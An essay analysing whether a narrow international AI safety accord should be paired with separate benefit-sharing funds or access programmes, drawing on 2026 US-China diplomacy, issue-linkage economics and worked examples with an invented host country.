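# Pairing a Narrow AI Safety Accord with Separate Benefit-Sharing Instruments

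## What is a parallel-track design for an AI safety accord?

In a parallel-track design, states negotiate an artificial intelligence (AI) safety accord alongside one or more benefit-sharing instruments. The accord's only purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The benefit-sharing instruments, which can be a fund, a resolution, an organisation or an access programme, give other countries a larger share of AI's economic and social gains. Diplomats bargain over the accord and the instruments as a package but write them as legally separate texts. The benefits are meant to attract countries that care little about the accord itself, and the separation is meant to keep development policy out of the safety body's work.

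The package is a proposal, though some possible pieces of it exist. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported a first bilateral arrangement on AI incidents. The United Nations has AI resolutions and is debating a fund.

### Why keep the accord narrow?

Any agreement limits a state's freedom to set its own rules, and this loss of sovereignty tends to grow with the number of subjects the agreement covers. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, therefore proposes binding rules for states only on loss of control over the most advanced systems and on the misuse of AI in biological, cyber or military attacks. Technical cooperation on testing and incident reports would be voluntary, and national governments would keep control of everything else, including content rules, data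 policy and industrial strategy. The paper's model is bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could bring down the global financial system and left the rest of banking to national supervisors.

The binding rules would apply to models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) that also show evidence of unusual capability. That compute threshold is ten to a hundred times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the accord would cover only the most advanced models. Because the rules depend on what a system can do and not on who built it, American and Chinese models would face identical duties, and Stauffacher thinks rivals could negotiate on that basis.

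Rivals may also find a short list of risks easier to agree on because they already share the same concerns. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds the same few worries recurring in American, Chinese, European and Gulf policy documents. Cooperation is also complicated and expensive, which is another reason to keep the accord narrow. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* offers four reasons that can justify cooperating: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to wherever rules are weakest, countries' unequal capacity to govern AI, and the need for compatible systems. Catastrophic risk clearly meets the cross-border criterion, but unequal capacity is a reason to help poorer governments, which a strictly narrow accord would not do.

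The term "narrow" is also imprecise. Stauffacher and the GCSP article both draw on the same report, a global compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, but they list different risks. The article includes mass persuasion and manipulation among the four extreme risks, while Stauffacher omits it and leaves content rules to each country. A safety body with persuasion in its mandate would be arguing about speech within a year or two, and a narrow accord is supposed to avoid such disputes.

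### What developing countries ask for

Most countries have had little part in AI diplomacy. Stauffacher cites a 2024 finding by a UN advisory body that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven belonged to all. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a later survey of 40 countries, which found that only six had signed all five of the main international AI safety declarations. Some of the initiatives came from clubs such as the G7, which most states cannot join, so a country's absence doesn't show that it refused to take part.

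The absent countries have said publicly what they want. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, joined China in calling AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for finance, technology transfer and lasting help with institutions. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, went further on some points. It called for mandatory technology transfer and backed a Global Fund on AI, whereas the Group of 77 spoke of voluntary financing. Behind these requests is a wide gap in AI use. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to BISI's *International AI Safety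 Report 2026*, a think tank's digest of the scientific report of that name.

No amount of funding would meet developing countries' demand for a say in AI governance. The South Centre also asked for a real role in setting safety approaches and evaluation methods. In September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the UN Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in writing, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

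Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject binding rules that look like the leading countries "pulling up the ladder" behind them, so access has to be part of the same bargain. His prediction is a reasonable reading of the diplomacy, but neither the Group of 77 nor the South Centre threatened to stay out of a safety accord if the money did not come, and governments that want both safety and development might sign anyway.

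### The vocabulary of linkage

Negotiators call this kind of bargain issue linkage. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) defines it as the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement. Agreement on one issue then depends on agreement on another. For example, a government might accept inspections of its data centres only if the same talks give its universities computing time.

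Governments can link a safety accord and a benefit-sharing instrument "either politically or legally", a distinction Trachtman (2002) makes about trade policy in *Institutional Linkage*. A legal link uses binding text to make a duty or right under one instrument depend on the other. For example, a clause could stop an AI fund's payments to a country when inspectors find an undeclared training run. A political link rests on timing, statements or mutual expectation rather than binding text. Ministers might sign the safety accord in the morning and announce the fund in the afternoon, with everyone present understanding that neither would have happened alone.

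Conditionality means giving a benefit only to states that meet a set condition, as when a programme sells cheap access to advanced models only to countries that have ratified the accord. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list conditionality among the strategic reasons a leading AI state might have for sharing benefits. Conditionality overlaps with legal linkage, but a donor can also impose a condition as its own policy, even if no treaty mentions it.

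Mission creep is the growth of a body's work beyond its founding purpose. It would happen to an inspectorate for very large training runs if its members later told it to rule on AI and unemployment, or to decide which countries should get chips. The loss a state sees for itself when an agreement's mandate widens can be called a scope cost. Scope costs are likely to fall most heavily on the frontier states, the countries whose companies develop the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China.

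### Five designs

A negotiator could arrange safety and benefits in at least five ways. The table runs from no legal linkage to the most.

| Design | How safety and benefits relate | Parallel-track? |
|---|---|---|
| Accord alone | States sign a safety accord and offer nothing alongside it | No |
| Unlinked tracks | Both instruments exist, each with its own talks, timetable and members | No, because there is no package |
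| Politically linked tracks | One bargain produces two texts, and neither text depends on the other | Yes |
| Members-only benefits | The benefit instrument admits only members of the accord; the accord has no clause about benefits | Borderline |
| Single treaty | One treaty, or a framework convention with protocols, covers both | No |

Strictly speaking, the first three designs have no legal linkage, and only diplomacy separates unlinked from politically linked tracks. Legal linkage can be stronger or weaker. Kim notes in *Disguised Protectionism and Linkages to the GATT/WTO* that members of the world trade system tied outside issues to it at varying depths. Members-only benefits are a borderline case because the legal condition runs one way. The fund's rules refer to the accord, but a state's safety duties would continue if the fund collapsed, and the safety body would have no say over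 grants.

A framework convention is a parent treaty with general aims and shared institutions, to which states later add protocols containing specific duties. Safety and benefits could each have their own protocol, but the two would still share a parent treaty and, usually, a governing conference whose agenda covers both. The arrangement therefore counts as a single-treaty design.

Stauffacher's proposal has features of more than one row. He wants a narrow binding instrument and a single negotiated bargain on risk and access, which fits politically linked tracks. But his precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the promise to share peaceful technology is in the treaty itself.

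### One country, five offers

Kavara is an invented country with cheap hydropower, a large foreign-owned data centre, and two universities with small clusters of AI chips, but no company that trains frontier models. It is a host state, meaning that it does not lead in AI but has compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) that others could use.

Even an accord with a narrow purpose could place a heavy burden on Kavara, depending on how it is drafted. Under Stauffacher's threshold, the universities could carry on as before, and duties would arise only if someone used the data centre for an enormous training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a draft agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence is much stricter. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to move into a monitored facility.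 Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the universities might well lose theirs.

Kavara joins if *s* + *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the yearly cost of joining, *s* is the extra safety Kavara gains from its own membership, *b* is the value of the benefits on offer, and *p* is the amount, between 0 and 1, by which joining raises its chance of receiving them. For illustration, suppose *c* is $10 million, *s* is $4 million and *b* is $8 million.

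With the accord alone, Kavara stays out because 4 is less than 10. The value of *s* is low because other countries' restraint protects Kavara whether or not it signs. Unlinked tracks make Kavara richer but don't enlarge the accord, because Kavara can collect from the fund without joining. So *p* is zero and the sum is unchanged.

When the tracks are linked politically, the outcome is harder to predict. Donors signal that countries outside the accord can expect less generous treatment, and Kavara has to guess whether they mean it. On these figures it joins only if *p* exceeds 0.75, which is a high threshold for an unwritten understanding to meet. *Linkages* (Leebron, 2002) quotes Robert Keohane's warning that side-payments between related issues may become less feasible when the issues fall under different regimes. However, the benefits could also work by lowering *c*, part of which is the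 political embarrassment of signing what looks like a rich countries' cartel. If a visible and funded programme reduces that embarrassment enough to bring *c* down to $6 million, Kavara needs a *p* of only 0.25. Much of the case for the parallel-track design depends on this second effect, and its strength will differ between countries.

Members-only benefits bring Kavara in if the fund pays reliably, because *p* is then close to 1 and 12 exceeds 10. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade once had a comparable clause, which required its parties to join the International Monetary Fund or accept a special exchange agreement. Leebron points out that membership linkage is available only when both subjects already have formal regimes, so the fund could not apply this rule until the accord existed and had members. He also notes that linkage can create new disputes, because the parties have to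 agree on which norms to link. Here, they would have to decide whether Kavara qualifies by ratifying or by passing its inspections. If ratification is enough, Kavara can sign, take the money and delay complying.

A single treaty looks best for Kavara because it makes the benefits a treaty right. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation of this type, with a mechanism for distributing the gains of AI research among its member states. Negotiators might handle such a treaty as a single undertaking, which means that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, as the *Illinois Law Review* online symposium on “Retooling Trade Agreements” explains. This can persuade reluctant states to join. Leebron remarks that many parties to the old trade agreement would not have joined the later one on services without linkage.

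It can also push a state out. Suppose a frontier state decides that the scope cost is too high and walks away. The accord now prevents much less, so *s* falls to $1 million, and Kavara's total of 9 no longer covers its cost of 10. Kavara then stays out too, even though the benefits are still offered, at least on paper.

In theory, combining two issues in a single agreement can help or hurt cooperation, depending on how the issues relate. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, an economic analysis of how many agreements states should have, finds that a single agreement helps when the issues are separable, because a state that values one part highly has good reason not to risk it by cheating on the other. It helps more when the issues are substitutes. It hurts when they are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other more valuable, because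 losing both at once is then less of a punishment than the two separate losses added together. Safe AI and access to AI could plausibly be complements, since access is worth more when the systems are safe.

### Two tests

Any of these packages has to pass two tests. One is whether it brings in and keeps the countries that a broader treaty would have brought in. The comparison has to be with the broader treaty because almost any offer would attract more countries than no offer. Signatures alone are weak evidence. Poast separates the claim that linkage makes agreement more likely from the claim that it keeps states committed afterwards. A package could do the first and fail at the second, for instance if Kavara left once its grant ran out.

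The other test is whether the mandate stays narrow, so that some years after the accord takes effect the safety body still does only the work its founders gave it. Its agenda, budget and new legal powers are better evidence of this than the wording of the accord's first article. A separate fund removes one source of pressure on the mandate, but members can still vote to give the body new tasks. The GCSP article recommends starting with narrow, practical measures on the ground that in aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance "the architecture grows from there", but a government worried about a widening mandate could read the same history as a warning.

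## Which countries does a narrow AI safety accord need?

No safety accord between states exists yet. The closest is a September 2026 arrangement in which the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. It sets no limits on what either country may build and offers nothing to other countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system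 to China*). China's commerce ministry counted these talks as the first AI dialogue and placed them under the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

Expectations for the leaders' summit a few days later were low. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Bloomberg, cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The United States calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear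 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, and had not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

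Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result came from Bessent, who said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI take major military action autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The meeting produced less on civilian AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. In the Chinese embassy's account, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account set out no specific new rules, according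 to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

An alert channel can still be useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He said named contacts and agreed categories of incident could prevent a miscalculation early in a crisis. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Even a working channel would only carry news of a dangerous training run, without giving either country a right to stop it.

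The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is separate from this diplomacy. It consists of voluntary commitments that companies make to the US government, and it creates no duties between states. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those audits might one day supply evidence for an agreement that does create duties between states.

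### The Global Compact and the size of a covered training run

The most complete proposal for a narrow accord is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which the Strategic Foresight Group launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The compact covers four risks, while Stauffacher's narrower version would impose obligations on states only above a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) reports that people at the launch looked to the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control agreements for lessons. Two of those models differ in membership. About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never joined. It has still done much good, because most of the countries that stopped laying mines had mines to lay. The main nuclear arms control treaties had two parties, which owned nearly all the weapons. Frontier AI today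 looks more like the nuclear case.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the hardware costs $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity. At the upper threshold of 10²⁷, the figures are ten times higher. Very few countries have a site of that size, so most signatories would accept duties that do not yet apply to anything on their territory.

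### Four groups of countries

The table sorts countries by what they could do to help or hinder the accord. Some belong in more than one row. The United States, for instance, designs both the leading chips and the leading models.

| Group | Examples | If it stays out | What joining costs it | What it might want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | United States, China | The accord loses most of its purpose | Slower releases, inspections, risk to secrets | Equal limits on its rival; for China, also chips |
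| Chip suppliers | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Non-members can equip large data centres | Lost sales, possible retaliation | Market access, compensation, a say in export rules |
| Host states | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Developers have somewhere to move | Inspections, lost tenants | A dependable supply of chips, local computing time |
| The rest | Most of Africa, Latin America and the Pacific | Little direct harm now; weaker legitimacy and gaps later | Paperwork, limits on future plans | Money, training, a vote |

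**Frontier states** would be donors to a benefit instrument, so it cannot induce them to join an accord. Most of what they want would have to come from each other. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. Chip controls are the obvious example, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington objects to distillation, the training of one model on another's output. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns", which China called groundless. If either dispute blocks an accord, benefit-sharing such as a training fund for African universities will not resolve it.

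Few places can make the equipment for a large training run, which gives **chip suppliers** leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory they need. If the suppliers join, the members can refuse to equip anyone who won't accept the rules. The suppliers' economies are rich, so they would want protection for their sales more than aid. Their leverage may fade if China learns to build its own advanced chips. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind", though he was defending export controls and had reason to say so.

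Taiwan is also legally difficult to include because it is not a UN member and China opposes its joining treaties as a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, so a workaround is possible. Otherwise, Taiwan would have to match the accord's export rules voluntarily.

American policy already reflects the importance of **host states**. AsiaOne reports that the November chip restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The US government evidently believes that developers can get around limits at home by using data centres abroad. The restrictions were about competition with China, but a safety accord would face the same problem whenever a company wanted to avoid a test or inspection.

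For **the rest**, joining or staying out has little immediate effect. A country without a large cluster cannot host a covered run, and other countries' restraint protects it either way. But it can report incidents, and its vote matters in any UN process. It may also have other offers of AI cooperation. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026). A benefit instrument attached to the accord would attract those countries only if it gave them something their partnerships did not.

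### The case for a small club

An accord among the United States, China and the main chip suppliers would cover most of the present danger. The United States and China make the most powerful models, and Lim and Kok describe China as only slightly behind. The chip suppliers could limit what countries outside the accord can build.

A small group should also be easier to negotiate with, although the experience of 2026 is not encouraging. Three summits between just two parties have not produced a public definition of an incident. Adding 190 governments probably would not have made this faster, but the slow progress suggests that even a small group may not agree quickly on deep commitments. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the alert system would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing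 for an advantage. He also thought that private sector involvement was essential and that the system lacked it.

American policy currently favours a small accord. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen, telling an Asia-Pacific gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. A large membership with a standing conference and majority votes is what his administration says it will refuse, even if the first text is narrow.

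### Safe havens and future data centres

One argument against limiting the accord to the club is that some developers can move. A company will train in a non-member state if obeying the accord costs more than moving. Chip suppliers can make moving more expensive by refusing to equip data centres outside the accord, but they cannot easily recall chips already delivered. The club would therefore have to add countries that already host large clusters first.

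Persuading them could be expensive. Kavara, the invented host state in the earlier example, would join if *s* + *p* × *b* was greater than *c*. A haven has two further things to consider: *r*, the yearly income it would earn from developers avoiding the rules, and *k*, what it would lose by staying out, such as its supply of new chips. It joins if

*s* + *p* × *b* + *k* > *c* + *r*.

In this example, *s* is still $4 million, *b* is $8 million, *c* is $10 million and *r* is $30 million, and members are certain to receive the benefit. The left side is then $12 million plus *k* and the right side is $40 million, so Kavara joins only if staying out would cost it more than $28 million. Without any such penalty, the benefit would have to exceed $36 million a year. Pressure from chip suppliers can therefore replace a good deal of benefit-sharing, but that pressure also makes the accord look more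 like the cartel that developing countries fear, which raises *c*.

The number of possible havens will probably grow. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a system that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁴. The run would need about 1,100 chips instead of 29,000 and cost about $34 million, which dozens of countries could afford. It would also fall far below the accord's threshold. The members could lower the threshold, but they would then be regulating data centres in countries that had no part in writing the rules.

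How soon an accord needs wide membership depends on the risks it covers. By the time a small state can train today's best system, the leading countries will have better ones. Defenders with those stronger models may be able to find and repair the software flaws that the older model can exploit, and the risk of losing control of the most advanced system stays wherever that system is. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can still do so when better models exist elsewhere. A small group of countries could therefore manage the risk of losing control for years, while an accord that also covers biological weapons needs wide membership sooner. Models whose weights anyone can download make biological misuse even harder to prevent, because people can use them without a large training run.

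### Legitimacy and the Chinese position

Supporters of wide membership also argue that countries will not respect rules made without them. This is hard to test. A government might resent the accord and still comply, particularly if it has no covered data centre and wants to keep buying chips. Resentment would matter more when members needed a government's help, for example to trace chips smuggled through its territory or to admit inspectors to a data centre there.

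A more concrete reason to take legitimacy seriously is that China, one of the two indispensable members, says it matters. In September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The spokesperson replied that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's support for the UN is partly self-interested, because it gains influence by presenting itself as the developing world's partner, but that support could still make it harder to get China to ratify an accord with closed membership.

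The two frontier states thus have conflicting preferences about membership. The United States might reject an accord run through the UN, and China might not accept a private arrangement as the final settlement. The parallel-track design is a possible compromise, in which the safety accord would start small and others could join later, while the UN would host the broader discussion of development. Whether China would accept that division is unknown. It has agreed to a bilateral dialogue alongside UN talks, but a binding accord would require much more of it.

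### How much benefit-sharing, and for whom?

If a small club is enough, the accord needs almost no benefit-sharing with developing countries. Its founders would bargain over inspections, chips and distillation, and might compensate suppliers for lost sales. There could be good moral or commercial reasons to fund AI skills in poorer countries, but the accord would not depend on that funding.

If safe havens are the main worry, a few host states need large offers. A short course for officials will not persuade a government to turn away tenants worth tens of millions of dollars, but reliable access to chips, computing time for local firms or investment in the electricity grid might. Countries likely to build large data centres in the next few years should also receive offers, which may cost less if made before those countries have tenants to lose.

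Legitimacy calls for modest offers to many countries, along with a role in making the rules.

These aims can compete for the same budget. Suppose that fifteen host states each need $36 million a year to join, as Kavara did without a penalty, and that 120 other countries with lower costs each need $2 million. The total is $780 million a year, including $540 million for the hosts. Dividing that sum equally would give every country about $5.8 million, which is more than enough for the 120 others to join but too little for any of the hosts. Allocating the money by need would probably make the mismatch worse, since several likely hosts are rich. A single benefit instrument will therefore have difficulty serving both aims, and a package that aims at wide membership may need a development fund for most countries and a separate compute arrangement for the hosts.

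## Does offering benefits bring more countries into an agreement?

The budget for host states and poorer countries was based on the assumption that a large enough offer brings a country into an agreement. Economists have studied when that is true since the 1970s, and political scientists have looked for the effect in military alliances and environmental treaties. Most of their results favour offering benefits. There is much less evidence on whether benefits work as well when a separate instrument provides them, or on how the states that pay for them behave.

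### Why a package can succeed where single deals fail

Tollison and Willett made the basic argument in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). An agreement can produce a net gain for two countries and still fail because one of them would lose. The winner could compensate the loser in cash, but governments rarely do this. They can instead link the agreement to a second issue on which the loser gains and the winner loses.

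Suppose a frontier state would gain 10 from a safety accord and a host state would lose 2, while the host would gain 5 from a compute-sharing deal and the frontier state would lose 4. If each deal were offered alone, the host would veto the accord and the frontier state would veto the compute sharing. As a package, the two deals leave the frontier state 6 better off and the host 3 better off, so both can sign. If the frontier state would lose 12 from sharing compute, perhaps because it feared what the host might build, it would veto the package too.

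Taken to its limit, this argument implies that countries should negotiate everything at once. In *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, Conconi (2018) raises the practical objection that every extra issue or party makes talks slower and more expensive. This may be why countries link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in global ones. She also cites sceptical political scientists, including Andrew Moravcsik, who regards many linkages as symbolic statements with little substance, and James Morrow, who argues that linkage can make agreements less effective.

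### Negotiating, joining and enforcing

Giovanni Maggi's 2016 survey of the theory, which Conconi follows, separates linkage in negotiation, in participation and in enforcement.

Negotiation linkage is the joint bargaining already described. Because a parallel-track package produces more than one text, the order in which the parties finish them matters. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which countries bargain over trade and pollution. A country that exports polluting goods wants the trade deal settled first, because free trade enlarges its polluting industries and strengthens its bargaining position in the pollution talks. An AI host could gain in the same way if the chips arrive before the safety talks end, because it would have a larger data-centre industry to protect and could ask for more in return for accepting inspections.

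Participation linkage uses the benefits of one agreement to draw countries into another. Safety is largely a public good, so countries can benefit from a safety accord without joining it. A pool of computing time is a club good, meaning that its members can exclude others. If access to the pool depends on joining the accord, countries that free-ride on safety miss out on the computing time. The European Union applies this principle in a trade scheme that offers extra tariff cuts to vulnerable developing countries that have ratified a set of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

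With enforcement linkage, a breach in one area brings a penalty in another. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1990, in a study of firms that compete in several markets, that linkage can achieve nothing. Applied to governments, their result means that if the countries are alike and the issues are alike and independent, linkage doubles both the punishment and the temptation to cheat, because a country that means to cheat will cheat on both issues at once. Nuno Limão later found that when independent issues differ, linkage can strengthen cooperation on one at the expense of the other. An AI package might therefore make the accord firmer but the compute programme less dependable.

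### When a compulsory link backfires

All of this concerns what governments may do. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) calls a rule that they must take both agreements or neither a "tie-in". In its model, countries trade with one another and share a pollution problem. A joint agreement is stable if no country or group of countries can do better by leaving, after accounting for how the others respond.

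If a trade deal is tied to a pollution agreement, a country cannot drop its pollution limits and keep the trade deal. It will stay in the agreement if trade is worth more to it than pollution control costs.

But the rule also restricts everyone else. Suppose compliance is so expensive that one country leaves anyway. Without a tie-in, the remaining countries might abandon their own pollution limits and go on trading with each other. The defector would then no longer benefit from their pollution cuts, and if it foresaw this it might never have left. Under a tie-in, the remaining countries cannot abandon the limits without also giving up trade among themselves, so they keep cutting pollution and the defector benefits. Conconi and Perroni conclude that a tie-in is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to trade and outsiders can free-ride effectively on a partial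 agreement. It is more likely to do harm when compliance is costly and outsiders have little scope to free-ride.

Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, compares this kind of conditionality with two other regimes. Under open rules, governments can choose whether to link issues. Under separation, they may not punish a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another. A parallel-track package is closer to open rules, and would become separation only if a clause forbade the AI fund to drop a country for breaking the accord. Such a clause would usually reduce the penalty for defecting. It could also help, because members who cannot punish a defector may be unable to hold a partial agreement together, which would leave the defector nothing to free-ride on. Conconi suggests conditionality for small environmental problems and thinks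 separation may suit large ones such as climate change.

This carries over only partly to AI. As the Kavara examples showed, members-only benefits can keep in a host with modest costs but not a haven with a large income to lose. The threat to abandon the common effort is also less credible against a host than in the pollution model, because the frontier states would hardly drop their limits on dangerous training runs when one small country left. They might drop them if another frontier state left. If China withdrew, the United States would probably end its own limits quickly, and that threat helps keep China in. A treaty that made the United States give up the benefit fund when it ended its limits would weaken the threat.

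Carraro and Marchiori ask whether countries would vote to link two negotiations if they had to decide before either began. Linkage can bring more countries into the public-good agreement but leave fewer in the club-good one, so voters face a trade-off. A frontier state that wanted an AI fund mainly to win customers and friends might vote against restricting it to accord members, because the restriction would leave it with fewer of both.

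Johnson and Urpelainen argue in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* (2012) that states have reason to merge two regimes when cooperation on one issue makes cooperation on the other harder, and can leave them separate when it makes the other easier. By that standard, whether to combine benefit-sharing with a safety accord depends on the benefit. A course for AI regulators helps the accord, and any organization could run it. Chips could enable the activities the accord is meant to limit, which is a reason to give the safety body some say over where they go.

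### An example with eight countries

In a hypothetical case, two frontier states want six host states to join an accord. In arbitrary units, each host gains 3 in safety from its own membership, loses 5 by joining, and is promised 4 in benefits, which arrive with probability *p*. A host that stays out receives nothing. A host therefore joins if 3 − 5 + 4*p* is at least zero, which means *p* must be at least 0.5.

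Each frontier state gains 3 from the other's membership and 2 from each host's. Six hosts expect 24*p* in benefits between them, and the frontier states split the bill, so each pays 12*p*. A frontier state may also bear a scope cost, *s*. (In the Kavara example, *s* was the safety gain.) With all six hosts in, a frontier state's total is

3 + 12 − 12*p* − *s* = 15 − 12*p* − *s*.

The example assumes that a single treaty makes the promise of benefits reliable (*p* = 0.9) but widens the safety body's mandate (*s* = 6). Separate tracks avoid widening the mandate but make the promise less reliable.

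| Arrangement | *p* | *s* | Each host gets | Each frontier state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord between the frontier states only | none | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Single treaty | 0.9 | 6 | 1.6, if the treaty existed | −1.8, so it refuses |
| Separate tracks | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Separate tracks, payers economise | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Separate tracks, weak promise | 0.4 | 0 | 0, because it stays out | 3 |

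A single treaty gives a frontier state a payoff of 4.2 − *s*, where *s* is the scope cost. The frontier states can instead sign an accord with only each other and get 3 each, so they prefer the treaty only if *s* is less than 1.2. Providing reliable benefits already lowers their payoff from the treaty, which leaves little room for other terms they dislike.

Each frontier state does 9.6 better under separate tracks than under the treaty, because it avoids a scope cost of 6 and keeps 3.6 that would have gone to the hosts. The hosts would be right to complain, since each receives 0.4 instead of the 1.6 it would have received under the treaty, but the treaty they prefer never comes into force. Benefits only move value between the eight countries, so lowering *p* creates none. Together, the eight gain 18 from separate tracks and would gain 6 from the treaty. The whole difference is the scope cost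 of the two frontier states.

### Why the payers let the promise slip

At *p* = 0.6 the hosts are slightly better off than they need to be. Each reduction of 0.1 in *p* saves each frontier state 1.2, so a frontier state can raise its total from 7.8 to 9 by letting delivery slip to 0.5. It can do this without openly breaking a promise, for example through a late budget vote or a slow export licence.

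If *p* is below 0.5, all six hosts leave and the payer's total falls to 3. A payer that knew this threshold would choose *p* = 0.5, but real payers have to guess where it is. If *p* = 0.6 is certain to keep the hosts and *p* = 0.5 carries some risk of losing them, the lower *p* gives the payer a higher expected total only if that risk is below 20%.

The temptation is greater if joining has large one-off costs. Suppose that 3 of the host's cost of 5 goes to setting up inspections and 2 to continued compliance. Once a host has spent the 3, it does better inside the agreement than outside even if the benefits stop, because the 3 it gains in safety exceeds the remaining cost of 2. The payers could then cut *p* to zero and get 15 each. Hosts that foresee this will not join, so it is in the frontier states' own interest to commit themselves to paying, for instance by putting money into escrow before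 ratification.

A generous programme also gives each of the two payers more chance to free-ride on the other. At *p* = 0.6, a frontier state that stops contributing halves *p* to 0.3 and loses all the hosts, which leaves it worse off. If it stopped contributing at *p* = 1, *p* would fall only to 0.5, which is just enough to keep the hosts in. It would then receive 15, while its partner still paid 12 and received 3. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013) study a related problem. In their model, donors decide whether to enter a multilateral environmental fund by anticipating the bargain that the fund will later strike with a recipient.

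### Which assumptions carry the result

The example favours separate tracks mainly because of three unmeasured numbers: the treaty's scope cost of 6 and the two values of *p*. If separate tracks delivered only 0.4, they would do no better than an accord between the frontier states. If the scope cost were 1, the treaty would beat that accord by only 0.2.

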